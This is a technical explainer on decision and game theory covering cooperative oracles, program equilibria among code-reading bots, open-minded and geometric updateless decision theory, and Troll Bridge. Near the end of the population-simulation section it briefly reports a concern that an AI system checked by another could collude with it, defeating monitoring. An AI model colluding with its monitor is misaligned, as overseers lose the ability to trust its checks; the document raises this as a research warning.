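The continuity requirement limits the theorem to players whose behavior changes continuously, however fast. This excludes a player who best-responds in matching pennies, because the best response jumps between heads and tails when the other player's probability of heads crosses one half. The oracle can randomize at exact ties, but this doesn't always fill the gaps left by such jumps. Suppose a player asks the oracle whether a fair coin lands heads with probability greater than one half. After a no, the player takes action 3. After a yes, it asks again, and takes action 1 on a second yes and action 2 on a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the three actions have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

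With x = 1 these are 1, 0 and 0, and with x = 1/2 they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The mixture halfway between them is 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4. Action 1 has a probability of 5/8 only when x is about 0.79, but then action 3 has a probability of about 0.21 instead of 0.25. No value of x produces the mixture, so the set of possible responses is not convex, and Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply.

### Chicken and an evening out

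Cooperative oracles can also improve on Nash equilibria in Chicken. Suppose swerving always gives a payoff of 2, and going straight gives 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. If the other driver swerves with probability s, going straight has an expected payoff of 3s, which equals 2 when s is 2/3. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, both drivers therefore swerve with probability 2/3, and each has an expected payoff of 2.

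Now let both drivers use a variant of the copying rule. Each goes straight with the same probability as the other, unless the other swerves more than 5/6 of the time, in which case it certainly goes straight. Two such drivers can settle on any shared probability s of swerving up to 5/6, and each then expects

2s² + 2s(1 − s) + 3s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s²

This expression is highest at s = 5/6, where each driver gets 25/12, or about 2.08. A cooperative oracle selects this outcome. The drivers crash one time in 36, but each does slightly better than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and better than the 2 they would get if both always swerved.

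The rule also does well against some other drivers. If an opponent throws its steering wheel out of the window, a driver following the rule goes straight too, so they crash and the opponent gains nothing from the tactic. Against an opponent that plays its best response, a cooperative oracle has the rule-follower go straight and the opponent swerve, for payoffs of 3 and 2. The opponent gets 2 in every consistent outcome, so the oracle picks the one best for the rule-follower.

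Sometimes Pareto optimality narrows the choice without settling it. Suppose one friend prefers seeing a film and the other prefers staying in to play board games, but both care about spending the evening together. Each goes wherever the other is more likely to go, switching quickly but smoothly around 50%. There are three consistent outcomes: both see the film, both stay in, or both are undecided and often miss each other. A cooperative oracle rules out the third. Under some cooperative oracles both see the film and under others both stay in, but the friends end up together either way because they consult the same oracle.

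### Ruling out outcomes in turn

The existence theorems don't show how players could find such an outcome themselves. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for this that had circulated informally at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The procedure divides the space of all the players' mixed strategies into small cells, and each player ranks the cells by its own utility at their midpoints. If two cells tie for a player, the one that is a Pareto improvement for the other players ranks higher.

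If the cells are very coarse, the Prisoner's Dilemma has only four of them. Each prisoner's probability of cooperating is either low (below one half, with midpoint 0.25) or high (above one half, with midpoint 0.75).

| First prisoner | Second prisoner | First prisoner's utility | Second prisoner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Low | High | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| High | Low | −0.25 | 1.25 |
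| High | High | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each player has a response rule like those in Garrabrant's bargaining procedure. A player rules out a cell if its response rule never lets it play its own part in that cell. In every round, a random draw makes each player responsible for some of the cells already ruled out. Each player may then change its response rule, as long as the new rule still rules out the cells that player is responsible for. A player may also rule out more cells, but only from the bottom of its own ranking. The procedure ends when one cell is left.

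The first prisoner starts by ruling out the high–low cell, where it cooperates with someone who mostly defects, and the second prisoner rules out the low–high cell. Of the two remaining cells, both prefer high–high to low–low. If the first prisoner is still responsible for ruling out high–low, it cannot also rule out low–low, because it would then have no acceptable response when the second plays low. A new draw can solve this by making the second prisoner responsible for high–low and the first for low–high. The second can then rule out low–low by always playing high, while the first plays high whenever the second does, which leaves only high–high.

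The procedure can always continue while two or more cells remain. Any two cells differ in at least one player's strategy, and some player whose strategy differs can rule out its least favorite cell by moving its own strategy toward the one in another remaining cell, provided that the draw gives the other players suitable responsibilities. The last cell is Pareto optimal among the cells, because any cell that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have ranked higher for every player, and the players would have ruled out the last cell first.

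In the comments, Demski pointed out a flaw in the procedure. A midpoint is only an approximation, and a tiny error can hide a huge improvement. Suppose the final cell gives three players 2, 2 and 3. Another cell's midpoint gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, but a point very near it gives 100, 100 and 3. Judged by the midpoints, the third player loses slightly, so the procedure may reject a cell that would be vastly better for the other two. Making the cells smaller does not guarantee a fix.

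The reply offered a weaker guarantee, that no available outcome makes every player better off by more than a small amount δ. This guarantee still holds under small errors and doesn't need the tie-breaking rule that Demski had also disliked. But it doesn't prevent the loss in Demski's example. The third player gets 3 either way, so the outcome 2, 2 and 3 still meets the guarantee.

### Where the theory stops

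Garrabrant called the rule for when one program depends on another a "clunky syntactic notion". A single query creates full dependence, however little the answer matters. Suppose the jailer has to give an extra ten-billionth of a unit of utility to whichever prisoner he chooses. Each prisoner then depends on him, and the three utilities still add up to zero, so every outcome with p = q becomes stratified Pareto optimal again. Garrabrant agreed that the prisoners should still be able to ignore the jailer, and thought that finding a better notion of dependence was the most interesting next step.

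The oracle also chooses only among the outcomes that the players' strategies allow, and the theory has no general method for finding good strategies. Copying works well between two copiers but is fragile. If the second prisoner cooperates with probability p − 0.05, or never when that is negative, the only consistent outcome is mutual defection. NicerBot avoids this by adding a margin instead of subtracting one, but this lets others exploit it slightly by cooperating less than it does.

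Copying also fails to take advantage of generous opponents. A copier cooperates with someone who always cooperates, and gets 1 when it could have had 2 by defecting. If an opponent instead cooperates ten percentage points more often than the player does, the player's best choice is to cooperate 90% of the time, for a payoff of 1.1. Researchers designed separate rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the evening out, and don't have a single principle that would produce all three.

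Garrabrant left the series unfinished because a co-author planned to turn it into a formal paper. When DiGiovanni later asked whether the paper had appeared, Garrabrant replied that he did not intend to return to the subject and that a researcher known as Diffractor had continued the work.

### Learning with a shared oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the oracle's answers. There is no general way to tell how close the approximations are at any point.

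*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended that work. The grain of truth problem goes back to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied players that repeat a game forever, learn from what they see and always play their best response. In 1993 they proved that such players eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, provided that each starts by giving positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is hard to meet because a player's best response to a broad class of strategies is usually too complicated to belong to that class, so players who consider only that class give zero probability to one another's actual strategies.

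The class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle avoids this problem. It includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues proved that players with such beliefs converge to approximate Nash equilibria in known repeated games. They proved a similar result for players who use Thompson sampling and don't know which game they are in. In Thompson sampling, a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

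Neither result determines which equilibrium the players reach, so the prisoners' problem remains. The players must also all use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

In these models, as in the 2015 work, a player compares its actions while holding the other players' strategies fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent reasons as in EDT, so it cooperates with an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers agents that already know their own strategy, while these are still learning about themselves.

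Meulemans and colleagues define embedded equilibrium, a counterpart to Nash equilibrium that accounts for real similarities between the agents. They prove convergence only to a subjective version, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about those similarities. The agents expect some similarity from the start because their prior favors worlds with short descriptions, and a world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

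A predictor with a reflective oracle can also learn the predictable part of its environment without a correct model of the rest. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits follow no computable pattern. The original form of Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that favors short programs, can fail to learn this repetition, but a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it. A player might likewise learn the predictable part of an opponent's behavior.

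### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code can also cooperate without an oracle. Each player submits a program that receives the other's code and returns an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only their own program. The simplest cooperative one consists of two CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this equilibrium is fragile, because two CliqueBots with slightly different code defect against each other.

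A program can avoid this by examining what the other program does instead of how its code is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. The programs' proof system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P itself. The same theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill, but here the statement that makes itself true is a useful one. Mutual cooperation and mutual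 defection both seem consistent with DupocBot's rule, as they do with the copying prisoners' rule, but the proof search settles on cooperation.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) translates this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The 159,000 lines of Lean include a solution to the open problem of what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

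Proof search has trouble with programs whose behavior depends on a failed search. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. No such proof can exist, because finding it would make the program cooperate and the proof false. The program therefore defects, but no proof that short can show this. For the same reason, DupocBot may fail to prove that an opponent will cooperate if the opponent does so only because its own search found no proof. In several such pairings, Duclaux and colleagues could show only that the result depends on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs of consistency must be.

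### Cooperation by simulation

Many real programs, such as large neural networks, are too opaque to prove much about, but it may still be possible to run them. εGroundedFairBot, a program from Oesterheld's earlier work, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating anything, and every program before it in the chain copies that result. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

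If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability

p = ε + (1 − ε)q

Two such programs settle where p = q, which requires εp = ε, and so p = 1. The small chance of unconditional cooperation leaves only the outcome that a cooperative oracle would choose. With ε = 0.05, the opponent's payoff is 0.1 + 0.9q, so it does best by always cooperating.

With three players, this simple method may never end. Each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average when ε is 0.05. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game each program simulates, and every simulation gets fewer rounds than the one that started it.

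With shared random numbers, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, simulation alone can't reach all the outcomes that programs comparing code can. The players no longer need a common oracle, but they still need a common source of randomness to get the full range of outcomes.

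### Selection in a population of programs

Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't remove the other equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a set of eight programs that included DupocBot and CupodBot. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2, mutual defection gave them nothing, and a lone defector got 3 while the other player lost 1. They found three groups of equilibria. In one, the players always cooperate. In another, they both cooperate 11/18 of the time and expect 1.5 each. In the third, they always defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

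They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All the populations they started at random ended in full cooperation. They also tried three other sets of programs. All the populations reached full cooperation with two of these sets, and 97.5% did with the third, which had ten programs. The results of two pairings in the set of eight depend on an unsolved question about proof length, so they had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation. In these simulations, competition nearly always led to the outcome that Garrabrant wanted an oracle to select, though all of them used the Prisoner's Dilemma.

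Duclaux and colleagues also limited how much the programs could see about each other. Except in narrow ranges where the programs could see very little, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in the best available equilibrium and in the outcomes the populations reached. They regard this partly as a warning, because some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to check another, and cooperation between the two would defeat the purpose.

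## An updateless agent unsure of its own values: bargaining between hypotheses

Bargaining can also help a single agent that doubts its own prior. An updateless agent judges every choice by its prior, so if the prior was poor, it can repeat the same harmful mistake forever. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that never ends.

### One coin toss, paid for every week

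In Demski's version, Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. For each week the agent pays, it would have received another $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. Under the agent's prior, each payment has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for gains it could have received only on heads, though it has known for almost two years that the coin landed tails.

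Several readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* were not persuaded. One pointed out that the problem is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and others said they would keep paying. Demski conceded that the story persuades only people who already share the intuition, and came to prefer another example, Lizard World.

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will find itself among lizards, who pay a reward R to any agent whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. Otherwise it will be on Earth and play Omega's ordinary game once. The policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5R. If R is above $4,950, the agent refuses Omega, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

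This difficulty already arose with No-mega, the being that rewards people for refusing Omega. Demski adds that such possibilities come from the broad prior an agent needs if it has to learn which world it is in. That prior gives some probability to a great many worlds, including strange ones like the lizards'. Anyone who says that an updateless agent pays Omega is assuming that none of these worlds matters. One reader replied that worlds rewarding an action might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

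He also defined a condition, Eventual Learning, that would prevent the endless payments. At time t, the agent acts as an updateless agent whose prior is the beliefs it had reached by an earlier time f(t), where f grows without limit. Suppose f(t) is the square root of t, with t in weeks, and the agent sees the coin land in week 10. It pays Omega through week 99 and stops in week 100, when its prior first includes the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the prior would always be older than the latest toss, and the agent would keep paying.

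Demski did not endorse this condition as a requirement for every rational agent. It has the usual drawback of updating, because in week 10 the agent would like to bind itself to pay after week 100 as well, and so has a reason to rewrite itself. In 2024 Demski could answer that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its own rule either. Demski and colleagues have since sketched such proofs, but they assume that the agent judges every change by its prior, which is in doubt here.

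### Possibilities the agent never considered

The term "open-minded" comes from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which discusses AI systems that hurry to make commitments before a rival does. Such a system may be unsure about some possibilities and may never have thought of others. When a closed-minded updateless agent discovers a new possibility, it sticks to its plan, whereas an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had thought of that possibility, and from then on follows the policy that is best by that prior.

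They illustrate this with Chicken. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A policy of always going straight makes him swerve, so she adopts it. Then he goes straight anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers go straight whatever they predict. Let c be the probability she thinks she should have given to meeting such a driver. Her old policy is worth −10c, and swerving when he goes straight is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10.

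If Alice is closed-minded, she crashes into the reckless driver. But an ordinary opponent who knows that she is open-minded can go straight to make the thought occur to her, so that she swerves. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent that always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior can't always avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to accept the exploitation.

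Demski applies the idea to people's doubt about their own prior. Suppose people have narrowed their prior down to two candidates and cannot tell which one represents their beliefs, but a capable AI could find out. If one candidate would lead to disaster by the standards of the other, they would want the AI to learn which is right and use it, instead of forever giving each an even chance. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

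A commenter objected that somebody might punish an agent for updating even on this question. Demski was willing to assume there were no such punishments to get clean results. He also thought an agent could compromise by accepting Omega's offer some of the time.

### Paying twice out of five

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor had both suggested treating the possibilities in a prior as parties to a negotiation. Demski tried this on a small case in which the agent starts with $500 and Omega visits five times about the same coin toss. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth if the coin lands heads and its final wealth if it lands tails.

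| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. One that maximized average wealth would pay all five times, ending with $50,500 or nothing.

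This calculation is the Nash bargaining solution with a disagreement point of zero wealth on each side, and the result depends on that disagreement point. If disagreement meant refusing every offer, each side would start from $500, and the tails side could only lose by paying. Demski recognized this problem and imagined the payments as part of a larger bargain from which both sides gain. He called the analysis hand-wavy and left a proper version as an open problem.

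### Puppies and rainbows

In the discussion of the 2024 essay, a reader doubted that an updateless agent has trouble learning. Suppose one envelope holds $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless machine with enough time will do the computation and open the right envelope, because that is the best policy according to its prior. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) responded with an example about an AI that has to learn what people value.

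An agent's designers have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows, with even odds. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If people value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing. Within three seconds of starting up, the agent will have observed enough to determine which people value.

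A policy specifies what to make in each kind of world. The last column of the table changes one assumption. There, people care about whatever they value just as much in the world that might have existed as in their own.

| Policy | Average value if only the actual world counts | Average value if both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
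| Make what people there value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, the best policy is to observe people and make what they value, so the updateless machine behaves as though it had learned. If both worlds count, the best policy is always to make rainbows. When rainbows are what people value, this policy is worth 100 in each world, or 200 in all, so its expected value is half of that, 100. The machine follows this policy even in a world where it has overwhelming evidence that people want puppies, so they get nothing they value.

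Demski explains that values can depend on a world that does not exist because facts inside one world can track what happens in another. Somebody might run a detailed simulation of the other world, and even if nobody does, mathematics contains a description of it. Anyone who cares about the patterns in an abstract mathematical system, whether or not a computer ever runs it, has values of this sort. Diffractor, who discovered the problem, named hypotheses with such values "nosy neighbors". Demski resisted giving them zero probability because human values may be like that.

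He presented the problem as one about values, but thinks it also covers doubt about which prior is correct. If one treats "people value puppies" as a fact about the world, doubt about values becomes doubt about how likely that fact is.

### The rule

Demski's proposal, which he calls Geometric UDT, is to choose the policy by bargaining between the hypotheses. The disagreement point is the policy of an agent that updates in the ordinary way, written π₀ here. For each hypothesis H, the gain from a policy π is the expected utility of π if H is true, minus that of π₀ if H is true. The agent picks the π with the highest product of gains:

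Π [E(u | H, π) − E(u | H, π₀)]

where the product runs over all the hypotheses. As a commenter pointed out, two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the agent has to consider only policies that leave no hypothesis with a loss.

In the case where both worlds count, an updating machine makes what people in its world value. This is worth 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Now let s be the machine's probability of making puppies in puppy-world plus its probability of making them in rainbow-world, so that s lies between 0 and 2. The gains are then

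if people value puppies: 90s − 90
if people value rainbows: 100(2 − s) − 100 = 100 − 100s

The rainbow gain is negative when s is above 1, and the puppy gain is negative when s is below 1. At s = 1, both are zero. No trade helps one hypothesis without hurting the other, so the machine can keep the updating policy. That policy's average value is 5 units lower under the machine's own prior, but people get 90 instead of nothing if they turn out to love puppies.

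Bargaining changes the result when each hypothesis assigns more value to what the machine makes in the other's world. Suppose puppies are worth 1 in puppy-world and 2 in rainbow-world, while rainbows are worth 1 in rainbow-world and 2 in puppy-world. Under the updating policy, each hypothesis yields 1. If the machine instead makes rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world, each yields 2. Each hypothesis gains 1 over the updating policy, and no other policy gives a higher product of gains, so the machine swaps.

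A plain updateless machine with even odds would also swap, but one that was 90% sure people value rainbows would not. Always making rainbows yields 3 if people value them, so its expected value is 2.7, compared with 2 for swapping. Demski's formula ignores these odds and still recommends the swap. He also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. With odds of 90 to 10, the machine then always makes rainbows in puppy-world and makes puppies in rainbow-world 65% of the time. This yields 2.35 if people value rainbows and 1.3 if they value puppies, compared with 1 in either case for an updating machine.

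### Still updateless, but for another prior

An agent that bargains in this way still maximizes expected utility under a fixed prior, but that prior is not its own. Demski relies here on "complete class" theorems, which link Pareto optimal policies to policies that are best on average under some prior. His earlier essay *Complete Class* (2018) uses these theorems to connect individual and group decisions.

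Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that a Pareto optimal policy for a machine with two owners maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its expected utility for one owner on the horizontal axis and for the other on the vertical axis. Because the machine can randomize between policies, the points fill a convex shape. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line determines the owners' weights, and no other policy has a higher weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, they work exactly like the prior of an agent that is unsure whose picture of the world is right.

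In their example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake 20. If the robot they own gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, which beats the 20 from splitting it. A single agent that starts with a prior of one half on each owner's view would learn its way to the same policy as this bargain, because seeing a red cake raises its weight on Alice's view to 90%, and seeing a green one does the same for Bob's.

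In the puppies and rainbows example, where both worlds count equally, the required prior for puppies is 10/19, or about 52.6%. The 2.6 points above an even split offset rainbows being easier to make, since 10/19 × 90 equals 9/19 × 100. All four policies tie under this prior, so the updating policy is optimal but not uniquely so. The bargain rules out always making puppies and always making rainbows, because each produces a loss under one hypothesis. It still allows making the opposite of what people value, which is worth as much under each hypothesis as the updating policy. In the example with 90% odds on rainbows, the prior that fits the machine's choice gives puppies a probability of one third instead of one tenth.

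Demski calls the agent's actual prior its honest prior, and the prior that the bargain produces its fair prior. An agent that acts on its honest prior may completely ignore the true hypothesis, whatever it observes. An agent that follows the bargain does at least as well, judged by each hypothesis, as it would have done by updating.

### Would rainbows be the right answer?

A reader of *Geometric UDT* thought the updateless machine was right. If people care equally about both worlds, it makes no difference which one they are in, so there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make whatever is cheaper.

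Demski agreed that the machine should make rainbows if even odds between puppies and rainbows are the best possible description of what people want. But he had in mind people who have true values and don't know them, so that the odds express only their ignorance. In that case, he argued, the machine should look for guarantees that hold whatever the true values are. The reader replied that caring equally about both worlds removes the difference between the two cases.

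Demski's rule has a guarantee only relative to an updating machine, not relative to a policy of always making rainbows. If people value rainbows, that policy is worth 200, compared with 100 under Demski's rule. People who give it up lose 100 if they value rainbows and gain 90 if they don't. At even odds, expected utility favors always making rainbows. Demski acknowledged that his argument rests on something other than expected utility, and compared it to a statistician's demand for a method that works whatever the true figure is. He suggested that a theory of uncertainty too deep for exact probabilities might justify this demand, but did not develop one.

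Another reader proposed changing the machine's goal so that it cares only about matching what it makes to the people it observes. This would bring back the easy version of the problem, in which an updateless machine learns. But if human values extend to other worlds, the machine would serve a simplified version of them.

### Opposites and divisions

Two exactly opposed hypotheses are enough to make the rule fail. Suppose the example with the swap also includes one hypothesis on which blue paint is good and another on which it is equally bad. Any change in the amount of paint produces a gain on one and an equal loss on the other, so the machine must leave the paint alone, and both gains are zero. The product for the swap becomes 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for making no deal. The rule therefore no longer favors the swap, even though it is a gain on two hypotheses and a loss on none. The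 jailer in Garrabrant's prison caused a similar problem for Pareto optimality.

Demski thought this could probably be fixed when only some hypotheses have opposites. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy is a Pareto improvement on any other. He expected this to be common when a machine learns its hypotheses from data, and suggested that the bargain might then include only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably contains what people really value.

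The result also depends on how one divides up the prior. In the example with the swap and even odds, if we list the rainbow hypothesis three times under different names, the formula without probabilities counts the rainbow gain three times, and the machine makes puppies in rainbow-world only 87.5% of the time. Raising each gain to the power of its probability removes this effect, because the three copies share the probability of the original.

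Probabilities do not help when one hypothesis gains from a policy and another loses. In Nesov's original counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails belong to a single hypothesis, paying Omega has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays. If they are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses, as an updating agent would. It would still pay in the symmetrical version, where an agent that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. Demski does not say how to divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

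## Troll Bridge: a problem that defeats policy selection, and the case for keeping counterfactuals

In policy selection, an agent uses its early beliefs to pick a policy, which it then applies to its later beliefs. This handles a slow predictor, a mathematical coin and the letter about the scandal, but it fails on Troll Bridge. There, an agent can cross a bridge for +10 or stay where it is for 0. A troll under the bridge has studied the agent's program. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Otherwise the troll does nothing.

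In the simplest version, the dumb reason is faulty logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so it seems the agent can cross and collect its 10.

The problem first appeared without a troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, as an objection to a proposal to define counterfactuals by proof length. Demski treated it more fully in *Troll Bridge* (2019), where he credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat.

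### A proof that the bridge will blow up

The agent looks for proofs of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this much", and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. It can prove that staying yields 0, so it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument starts from the assumption that PA proves B and that the agent crosses anyway.

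1. Since the agent crossed, it must have found a proof that crossing yields 10. PA therefore proves that crossing yields 10 and also that it yields −10. Both can be true only if the agent does not cross, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
2. PA can also verify that the agent's search found a proof that crossing yields 10. Given the agent's program, it follows that the agent crosses, so PA proves that too.
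3. PA now contains a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves B, then B is true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The agent finds the proof and does not cross the bridge.

A reader pointed out that Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The argument above avoids this by ending the supposition before applying the theorem.

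Unsurprisingly, this agent stays. A consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent could never have proved the bridge safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. The agent should be unsure, but it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities should do better. If it assigns the dumb reason a probability of p, crossing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, so it should cross whenever p is below one half.

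Demski's probabilistic agent is certain of whatever it can prove. It normally takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility, staying put if there is a tie. It also follows what he calls a chicken rule, which makes it immediately take any action it gives probability zero. As long as the agent's logic is consistent, this rule prevents it from proving what it will do, so its conditional expectations never become 0/0. If the agent crosses because of this rule, the troll now blows up the bridge.

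Suppose again that B has a proof and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Only the chicken rule, then, can have made it cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, so B is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, B does have a proof, and the agent never crosses.

The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it regards the explosion as certain if it crosses. Löb's theorem remains an obstacle here for agents that reason with probabilities, although moving from proofs to probabilities has helped elsewhere. According to Demski and colleagues, the theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that need a proof before they can trust their successors, and Stuart Armstrong noted that agents reasoning with probabilities do not face it there.

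The chicken rule is closely related to exploration. Garrabrant's agent in the five-and-ten problem took any action whose probability fell below ε, and setting ε to zero gives the chicken rule. If the troll punishes exploration, a similar proof works for an agent that explores at random. Demski called this a catch-22 because an agent can convince itself to take the $5 if it has no such rule, but having one can lead it to convince itself not to cross the bridge.

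Some readers thought the agent was right to stay. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge will blow up. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because he reasons that only bad players expose their queen and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate. Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a move that already looks foolish. He objected to circular reasoning in which the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He thought the probabilistic agent clearly reasons this way, but was less sure about the agent in PA, since it could never have taken the risk anyway.

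Another reader suggested that the agent wrongly reasons like an outside observer. An observer who knows its program and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. EDT has long faced the same criticism over the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An EDT agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the gene. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", since he had never found the original example convincing.

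### Why deciding early only delays the failure

An agent with a logical inductor may cross the bridge for many rounds, earning 10 each time and confirming with every crossing that the bridge is safe, and then stop crossing when it finds the proof. Ordinary reinforcement learners, which do no logical reasoning, have a milder problem. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner that starts out pessimistic never discovers that the bridge is safe, but one that starts out optimistic keeps crossing.

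Policy selection lets the agent choose a policy of crossing before it finds the proof, but in Troll Bridge this works only for a time. Choosing early worked for the digit of π because Omega can use a more distant digit in each round, which keeps it out of reach of the agent's early beliefs. The Troll Bridge proof stays the same from round to round. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski sketches a version of the proof that covers every sufficiently large n, where n is the agent's computing time. The agent chooses its policy after f(n) steps, and f(n) grows without limit, so the early stage is eventually long enough to find the proof, however slowly f grows. If finding it takes a million steps and f(n) is the square root of n, the agent crosses until n reaches a trillion and then never again, except when exploring.

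A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposed letting the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks dangerous. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still too poor to tell which thoughts are dangerous. The reader also suggested that an agent that had found the proof could go back to its earlier beliefs and take another path. Demski doubted that it could really forget. The decision to go back depends on what the agent has learned, so its restored beliefs are not those of an agent that never found the proof.

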